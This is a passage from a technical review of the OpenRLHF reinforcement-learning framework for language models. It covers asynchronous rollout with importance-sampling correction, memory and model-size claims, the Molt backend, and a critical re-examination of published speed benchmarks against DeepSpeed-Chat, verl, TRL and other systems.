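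vLLM's *async rl* describes three ways to pause. The engine can abort the unfinished requests and return what it has, wait for them to finish, or freeze them and continue later. OpenRLHF's description matches the last, which vLLM calls "keep". A response of 3,000 tokens might then contain 1,200 from version 7 of the actor and 1,800 from version 8. A much longer response could span several versions. The example in vLLM's *rlhf async new apis* swaps the weights partway through a batch and then uses version labels to find the switch in each output.

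The cache holds keys and values that version 7 computed for the first 1,200 tokens, and version 8 would have computed slightly different ones. vLLM's pause function has an option to clear the cache, which makes the engine recompute them. If the engine keeps them instead, version 8 generates the later tokens using version 7's keys and values, so the probabilities of those tokens don't exactly match either version's.

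### Correcting for old tokens

Importance sampling is a standard way to learn about one distribution from samples of another. If $q$ produced the samples and $p$ is the distribution of interest, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}f(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[f(y)\right]$$

provided that $q$ can produce everything $p$ can. For each token, the weight is

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{vLLM}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

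Here $\pi_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the probability the training engine computes for a token, and $\pi_{\mathrm{vLLM}}$ is the one vLLM recorded when it generated the token. If vLLM recorded 0.2 and the training engine computes 0.3, the token gets a weight of 1.5. Because vLLM records a probability for every token, this weighting works even when the model's weights changed halfway through the response. It also corrects for small numerical differences between vLLM and DeepSpeed, which exist even when both have the same model weights.

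Rare tokens can have enormous weights and dominate an update, so OpenRLHF limits them to a range, with 0.5 to 5 in its sample settings. The README of May 2026 lists three methods:

- Truncated importance sampling (`tis`) moves a weight outside the range to the nearest limit, so 8 becomes 5.
- `icepop` masks the token instead, so that it has no effect on the update.
- `seq-mask-tis` judges the whole response by the geometric mean of its token ratios.

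The geometric mean is necessary because the token ratios multiply across a sequence. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, the product is about 400 million, while the geometric mean is still 1.02. By version 0.11.2, the developers had replaced the three names with separate settings for the level (token or sequence) and the treatment (masking or clipping).

None of these corrections is exact. Clipping introduces bias, and masking discards the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two versions. Token-level weights correct only for the choice of each token given the text before it, not for the older actor having written that text.

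Hugging Face describes two more mismatches that updating the weights does not fix, both from DeepSeek's experience with its V3.2 model. If vLLM excludes unlikely tokens when sampling, the recorded distribution gives them zero probability, and the ratio is undefined. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, rounding differences can make the two engines choose different sub-networks. Training then changes parameters that were not used to generate the token.

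### Throughput against stability

OpenRLHF's developers describe the Hybrid Engine as the most stable mode, asynchronous training as faster, and partial rollout as the most aggressive. They recommend checking that a run converges in synchronous mode before switching, and they recommend importance-sampling correction with partial rollout. They advise against asynchronous training for small models, short responses and sparse rewards, and for small runs on one machine.

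This ranking is plausible, but the guide gives no measurements of the speed gained or the quality lost. Its example also doesn't fit the advice well, since it trains a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, where the reward usually depends only on the final answer. However, the responses can be up to 64,000 tokens long, and waiting for the slowest one wastes the most time when responses are long.

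### What other libraries chose

Hugging Face's March 2026 survey compares 16 open-source libraries but does not include OpenRLHF. When a reader asked why, one of the survey's authors replied that the list was an initial pass and invited the reader to add OpenRLHF. The table compares OpenRLHF's choices with the survey's findings. Many libraries support several options, so the counts overlap.

| Choice | Among the 16 libraries | OpenRLHF |
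|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Ray in 8 | Ray |
| Generation | vLLM in 14 | vLLM |
| Weight transfer | NCCL in at least 11 | NCCL, or CUDA IPC on shared GPUs |
| Training | Megatron in 8, DeepSpeed in 5 | DeepSpeed |
| Batches generated ahead | One in 4, a larger fixed limit in 9 | One by default, adjustable |
| Importance-sampling correction | 8, optional in 2 of them | Optional |

Ray, vLLM and NCCL are now common choices, and OpenRLHF adopted them early. DeepSpeed is less common, and only three of the 16 libraries (OAT, open-instruct and ROLL) support using it with both Ray and vLLM. The survey's main objection to ZeRO-3 is that it handles mixture-of-experts models inefficiently. Without a way to place whole experts on particular GPUs, every GPU has to gather all the experts, including those it does not use, which removes most of the saving from such models. OpenRLHF's DeepSpeed backend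 probably has the same weakness.

OpenRLHF's handling of old responses is close to what Hugging Face sees as the trend in production systems, a limited queue with optional importance sampling. However, OpenRLHF's developers recommend sharing GPUs between generation and training for most workloads, using the Hybrid Engine, while Hugging Face reports that all the libraries it surveyed converged on separate GPUs. This is weak evidence against the Hybrid Engine, especially for users with only a few GPUs, because Hugging Face set out to survey libraries designed around asynchronous training, which needs separate GPUs.

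## How large a model can it train, and how fast?

OpenRLHF's developers made three claims about size in 2024, each for particular hardware. According to OpenRLHF's May 2024 README, users could train all the weights of:

- a model with 70 billion parameters or more, with PPO, on 16 A100s
- a 7-billion-parameter model, with PPO, on four RTX 4090s, which are consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each
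- a 34-billion-parameter model, with DPO, on eight A100s.

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It needs no reward model, critic or rollouts, so only the model being trained and the reference model have to fit in memory.

The memory calculations support the 70-billion-parameter claim, though with little room to spare, and they also support the other two. Four 7-billion-parameter models need 252 GB, and four RTX 4090s have 96 GB. Adam offload reduces the total to 84 GB. Moving the gradients to the CPU as well reduces it to 56 GB, which leaves about 10 GB per card for generation and intermediate results. For DPO with 34 billion parameters, the two models need 612 GB of the 640 GB on eight A100s, which is too tight in practice. Adam offload reduces this to 204 GB.

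The developers have published no timings for these three setups. They also tested nothing above 70 billion parameters, although OpenRLHF's package page still advertises "70B+". In their own speed tests, the competing DeepSpeed-Chat also trained a 70-billion-parameter model, using 32 GPUs. The 2024 paper rates DeepSpeed-Chat's support for that size as "Limited" because its Hybrid Engine works with only some model architectures.

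### Molt and much larger models

Molt, the new backend for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, is a separate framework. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) says it "originated" from OpenRLHF. NVIDIA hosts the code, and Jian Hu is the paper's first author. Molt keeps Ray and vLLM but replaces DeepSpeed with NeMo AutoModel, an NVIDIA training library that uses PyTorch's own method of splitting parameters. Its results therefore don't measure what OpenRLHF can do with DeepSpeed.

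The largest model in the Molt paper is GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 753 billion parameters. Its training state takes about 12 TB, or 47 GB on each of 256 GPUs, so ZeRO-3 could store it. But ZeRO-3 makes every GPU gather all the experts, so each GPU would receive 1.5 TB of weights in each forward pass, which would take 30 seconds at 50 GB per second. Molt instead uses expert parallelism, in which each GPU keeps its own experts and receives the tokens routed to them.

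Hu and colleagues used Molt to train GLM-5.2 for 28 updates on 256 training GPUs. The token probabilities from vLLM and the trainer matched closely, but the reward stayed at about 0.56, so the run shows that Molt can operate at this size but not that the model learns. The evidence for learning comes from a 30-billion-parameter model, whose average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 46% to 66% over 1,464 updates. The paper also gives figures for models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters, but those are for supervised training with NeMo AutoModel alone.

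Molt reached 92% of the throughput of slime, a framework based on Megatron, with a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 H100s. The abstract of the first version, *Molt* (2026), had called the two "statistically comparable". Molt's developers also measured the benefit of asynchronous training, for which OpenRLHF's guide gives no measurements. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, asynchronous training cut the time for 12,000 updates from 165 hours to 69, a speedup of 2.4 times, and accuracy halfway through was almost the same. Overlapping generation and training can at most halve the time, so some of the gain must come from no longer waiting for the slowest responses.

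(The Molt paper's comparison table gives OpenRLHF no tensor, expert or context parallelism. That is wrong for at least tensor parallelism and for ring attention, a form of context parallelism, since OpenRLHF's package page lists a setting for each. Expert parallelism does seem to be missing, and it matters most for a model like GLM-5.2.)

### The 2024 benchmark

The only timings that OpenRLHF's developers have published at 70 billion parameters are from 2024. Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed-Chat by training Llama 2 models with PPO on 1,024 prompts, using the same number of A800 GPUs for each framework. They first tuned DeepSpeed-Chat by offloading the optimizer state and the frozen models, and fixed bugs that kept its Hybrid Engine from working with Llama 2.

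| Parameters | GPUs | DeepSpeed-Chat (seconds) | OpenRLHF (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16 | 855 | 471 | 1.82× |
| 13 billion | 32 | 1,529 | 609 | 2.5× |
| 34 billion | 32 | 3,635 | 1,526 | 2.4× |
| 70 billion | 32 | 10,407 | 4,489 | 2.3× |

At these speeds, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 80,000 prompts would take about four days with OpenRLHF and nine with DeepSpeed-Chat. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because OpenRLHF has changed a great deal and its developers now compare it with verl.

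The time saved comes from different stages at different sizes:

| Stage | 7B, DeepSpeed-Chat | 7B, OpenRLHF | 70B, DeepSpeed-Chat | 70B, OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 590 s | 263 s | 3,473 s | 2,253 s |
| Weight synchronisation | 66 s | 4 s | 1,158 s | 112 s |
| Scoring | 74 s | 33 s | 2,013 s | 323 s |
| Training | 126 s | 171 s | 3,763 s | 1,801 s |

At 7 billion parameters, OpenRLHF saves 384 seconds over DeepSpeed-Chat, 327 of them through faster generation. Its training is slower, probably because it uses only eight of the 16 GPUs for training, four each for the actor and the critic. At 70 billion, it saves 1,220 seconds on generation, 1,963 on training and 1,690 on scoring. It again trains on only eight GPUs, this time out of 32, but training takes less than half as long as in DeepSpeed-Chat. Hu and colleagues credit this to placing the models separately, which leaves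 room for larger batches on each GPU.

OpenRLHF achieved this with its GPUs idle most of the time. In the layout for 70 billion parameters, vLLM has 16 GPUs and each of the four models has four. Multiplying the duration of each stage by the number of GPUs it can use, then adding the results, gives the GPU time in use, which is about 40% of what was available. A system that kept more GPUs busy without running out of memory could have been much faster.

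Weight synchronisation takes 1% to 2.5% of OpenRLHF's total time, rising with model size. DeepSpeed-Chat's synchronisation times look like estimates, because they are exactly 10%, 12%, 20% and 25% of the combined time for generation and synchronisation at the four sizes, which is very unlikely for separate measurements. Hu and colleagues may have timed the two together and split the total using assumed percentages. This makes DeepSpeed-Chat's separate figures for generation and synchronisation unreliable but does not affect its totals. Even if all the time saved on synchronisation were counted under generation, training and scoring together would still account for more of the savings at 70 billion parameters.

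### Does generation take 80% of the time?

The same paper reports that generation takes 80% of training time, based on a profile of Llama 2 7B on A100s, and OpenRLHF's README repeated the figure in May 2026. In the benchmark, generation takes only 47% to 61% of OpenRLHF's time. The profile probably describes a system without vLLM, since DeepSpeed-Chat's generation share is much closer to 80%, at 69% for 7 billion parameters and 75% for 13 billion.

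The time saved by faster generation depends on how much of the run generation takes up. If generation takes 80% of a run, doubling its speed cuts the total time by 40%. If it takes 50%, the total falls by 25%. The 2025 text's figure of over 90% is for long reasoning responses.

### Did the trained model get better?

Hu and colleagues also tested in 2024 whether PPO training with OpenRLHF improved Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers to 160 prompts with those of the model it started from. The PPO model won 63.5% of the time, with a standard error of 3.8 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. A DPO model won 60.1%, too close to PPO to rank the two methods. PPO's answers were also 12% longer than DPO's on average, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. The test included no model trained with another framework, so it doesn't show how OpenRLHF's results compare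 with a competitor's.

### The 2025 comparison with verl

In the 2025 text, Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF 0.8.5 with verl 0.4.0 on eight H200 GPUs. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to reason at length, with response limits from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Both systems used the same settings and algorithm, DAPO, which is related to GRPO and can discard prompts whose responses all earn the same reward.

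They report average speedups of 1.22, 1.42 and 1.68 for the three sizes, and define each as the geometric mean of verl's time divided by OpenRLHF's. But the times in their own table give lower averages:

| Parameters | 1K tokens | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | Recalculated mean | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 7 billion | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
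| 14 billion | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.68 |

The reported 1.68 cannot be the average of these ratios, because it is higher than all four. Dividing verl's total time by OpenRLHF's gives 1.16, 1.10 and 1.51, which don't match the reported figures either. The error also appears in the abstract, where the headline result is a range of 1.22 to 1.68.

OpenRLHF is still faster in all 12 settings. Its lead ranges from 3% to 56%, but the smallest differences may be noise because the paper gives no measure of variation between runs. The paper reports that the advantage grows with model size and response length. That holds for the 14-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion the lead peaks at 2,000 tokens and nearly disappears at 8,000.

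DAPO cannot explain the speedup over verl, although Hu and colleagues partly credit it, because verl ran DAPO too. A more likely factor is how each system handles memory and batches, but the experiment does not isolate it. Hu and colleagues also limited each GPU to one example at a time to avoid running out of memory. This is very cautious for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a 140 GB GPU, and users who tuned either system would probably get different results.

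### TRL and DeepSpeed-Chat again

In the first of two more comparisons in the 2025 text, OpenRLHF took 1,657 seconds for one pass over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using GRPO, while TRL took 5,189 seconds. This 3.1-fold speedup is plausible because *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), from a separate group, reports a similar gap between TRL and verl. In its tests, verl processed 2.0 times as many tokens per second as TRL on GSM8K and 2.5 times as many on an internal task. The two studies used different models and settings, so the results can't be used to rank OpenRLHF against verl.

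In the second comparison, OpenRLHF took 237 seconds and DeepSpeed-Chat took 855.09, a speedup of 3.6 times. The DeepSpeed-Chat time matches the 2024 result for Llama 2 7B to the hundredth of a second, so Hu and colleagues almost certainly reused it. If the new OpenRLHF run used the same 16 A800s, OpenRLHF had become twice as fast in a year. But the comparison would then be between a newer version of OpenRLHF and an older version of DeepSpeed-Chat, and the speedup would be larger than any advantage that came from design alone.

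### How verl's developers measured OpenRLHF

verl's developers got the opposite result a year earlier. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, tested OpenRLHF 0.2.5 on up to 128 A100s, with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their headline range of 1.53 to 20.57 times covers three competitors, and the top figure is for NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner. For OpenRLHF, the results are:

| Test | verl's speed relative to OpenRLHF |
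|---|---|
| PPO, average over sizes and GPU counts | 3.25× |
| PPO, largest difference | 5.93× |
| PPO, 7 billion parameters on 128 GPUs | 1.68× |
| ReMax, 7 billion parameters on 128 GPUs | 1.53× |
| Safe-RLHF, 7 billion parameters on 128 GPUs | 1.71× |

ReMax is an algorithm without a critic, and Safe-RLHF adds a model that scores how harmful a response is.

Xibin Wu co-wrote both this paper and the OpenRLHF papers, so he is an author of results favouring each system. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Sheng and colleagues tested a much older OpenRLHF, with each model on its own GPUs, and used larger models and clusters. They attribute verl's lead mainly to dividing each model differently for generation and training, a feature they built on Megatron. In the 2025 comparison, verl apparently used PyTorch's parameter sharding instead, which resembles ZeRO-3. That test therefore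 probably left out the feature that had helped verl most at 70 billion parameters.

Sheng and colleagues' results are also a reason to doubt how far the 2024 OpenRLHF benchmark generalises. On average, they found verl 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF. This implies that OpenRLHF was only about 13% faster than DeepSpeed-Chat, whereas OpenRLHF's developers found a speedup of 1.8 to 2.5 times. The 13% estimate is rough because it divides one average by another, and the two benchmarks used different conditions. Sheng and colleagues forced all responses to be 1,024 tokens long, which removes the benefit of continuous batching in vLLM, and they turned off optimizer offload.

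The two groups roughly agree on how long OpenRLHF takes to synchronise weights. At 70 billion parameters, verl cut the time by up to 78 seconds, or 89%, which implies about 88 seconds for OpenRLHF and 10 for verl. OpenRLHF's developers measured 112 seconds. However, Sheng and colleagues found that the transfer takes up to 36% of a training step when generation and training use separate GPUs, compared with 2.5% in OpenRLHF's benchmark. The likely reason is that larger clusters shorten the other stages but not the transfer.

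They also compared ways of placing the models within verl alone, which removes most other differences between frameworks. From 16 to 64 GPUs, putting all the models on the same GPUs was fastest. Giving each model its own GPUs, as OpenRLHF did then, was fastest only for 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs. This is the best evidence that OpenRLHF's early lead over DeepSpeed-Chat owed more to vLLM than to separate placement, at least on small clusters. It also supports the OpenRLHF developers' later move to sharing GPUs.

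### Tests by other groups

Newer tests of OpenRLHF come from developers of other systems, who benefit if it looks slow. *RLHFSpec* (2025) describes a system built on verl that speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on eight L40S GPUs, it was up to 3.01 times as fast as OpenRLHF over a whole run and 1.50 times as fast as verl, which implies verl was about twice as fast as OpenRLHF.

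verl was only about 15% faster at generation, so most of this gap came from the other stages. According to *RLHFSpec*, OpenRLHF could not offload model parameters, so it had to train in smaller batches. But OpenRLHF could already offload its frozen models in 2024, and its Hybrid Engine moves the training state out of GPU memory during generation. The test may have used an old version or left these options off. They would make a large difference on an L40S, which has 48 GB of memory, because four 8-billion-parameter models need 36 GB on each of eight GPUs before any is allocated to vLLM.

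*MindSpeed RL* (2025) presents a framework for Huawei's Ascend chips and compares it with OpenRLHF and verl on 16 of them, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and responses of 8,000 tokens. The framework was 1.42 to 3.97 times as fast, a range that covers the comparisons with both OpenRLHF and verl. The developers tuned all three systems, but only theirs was designed for these chips. Their feature table lists OpenRLHF as lacking ring attention, which Hu and colleagues described the same month, so they may not have tested OpenRLHF with all its options for long responses.
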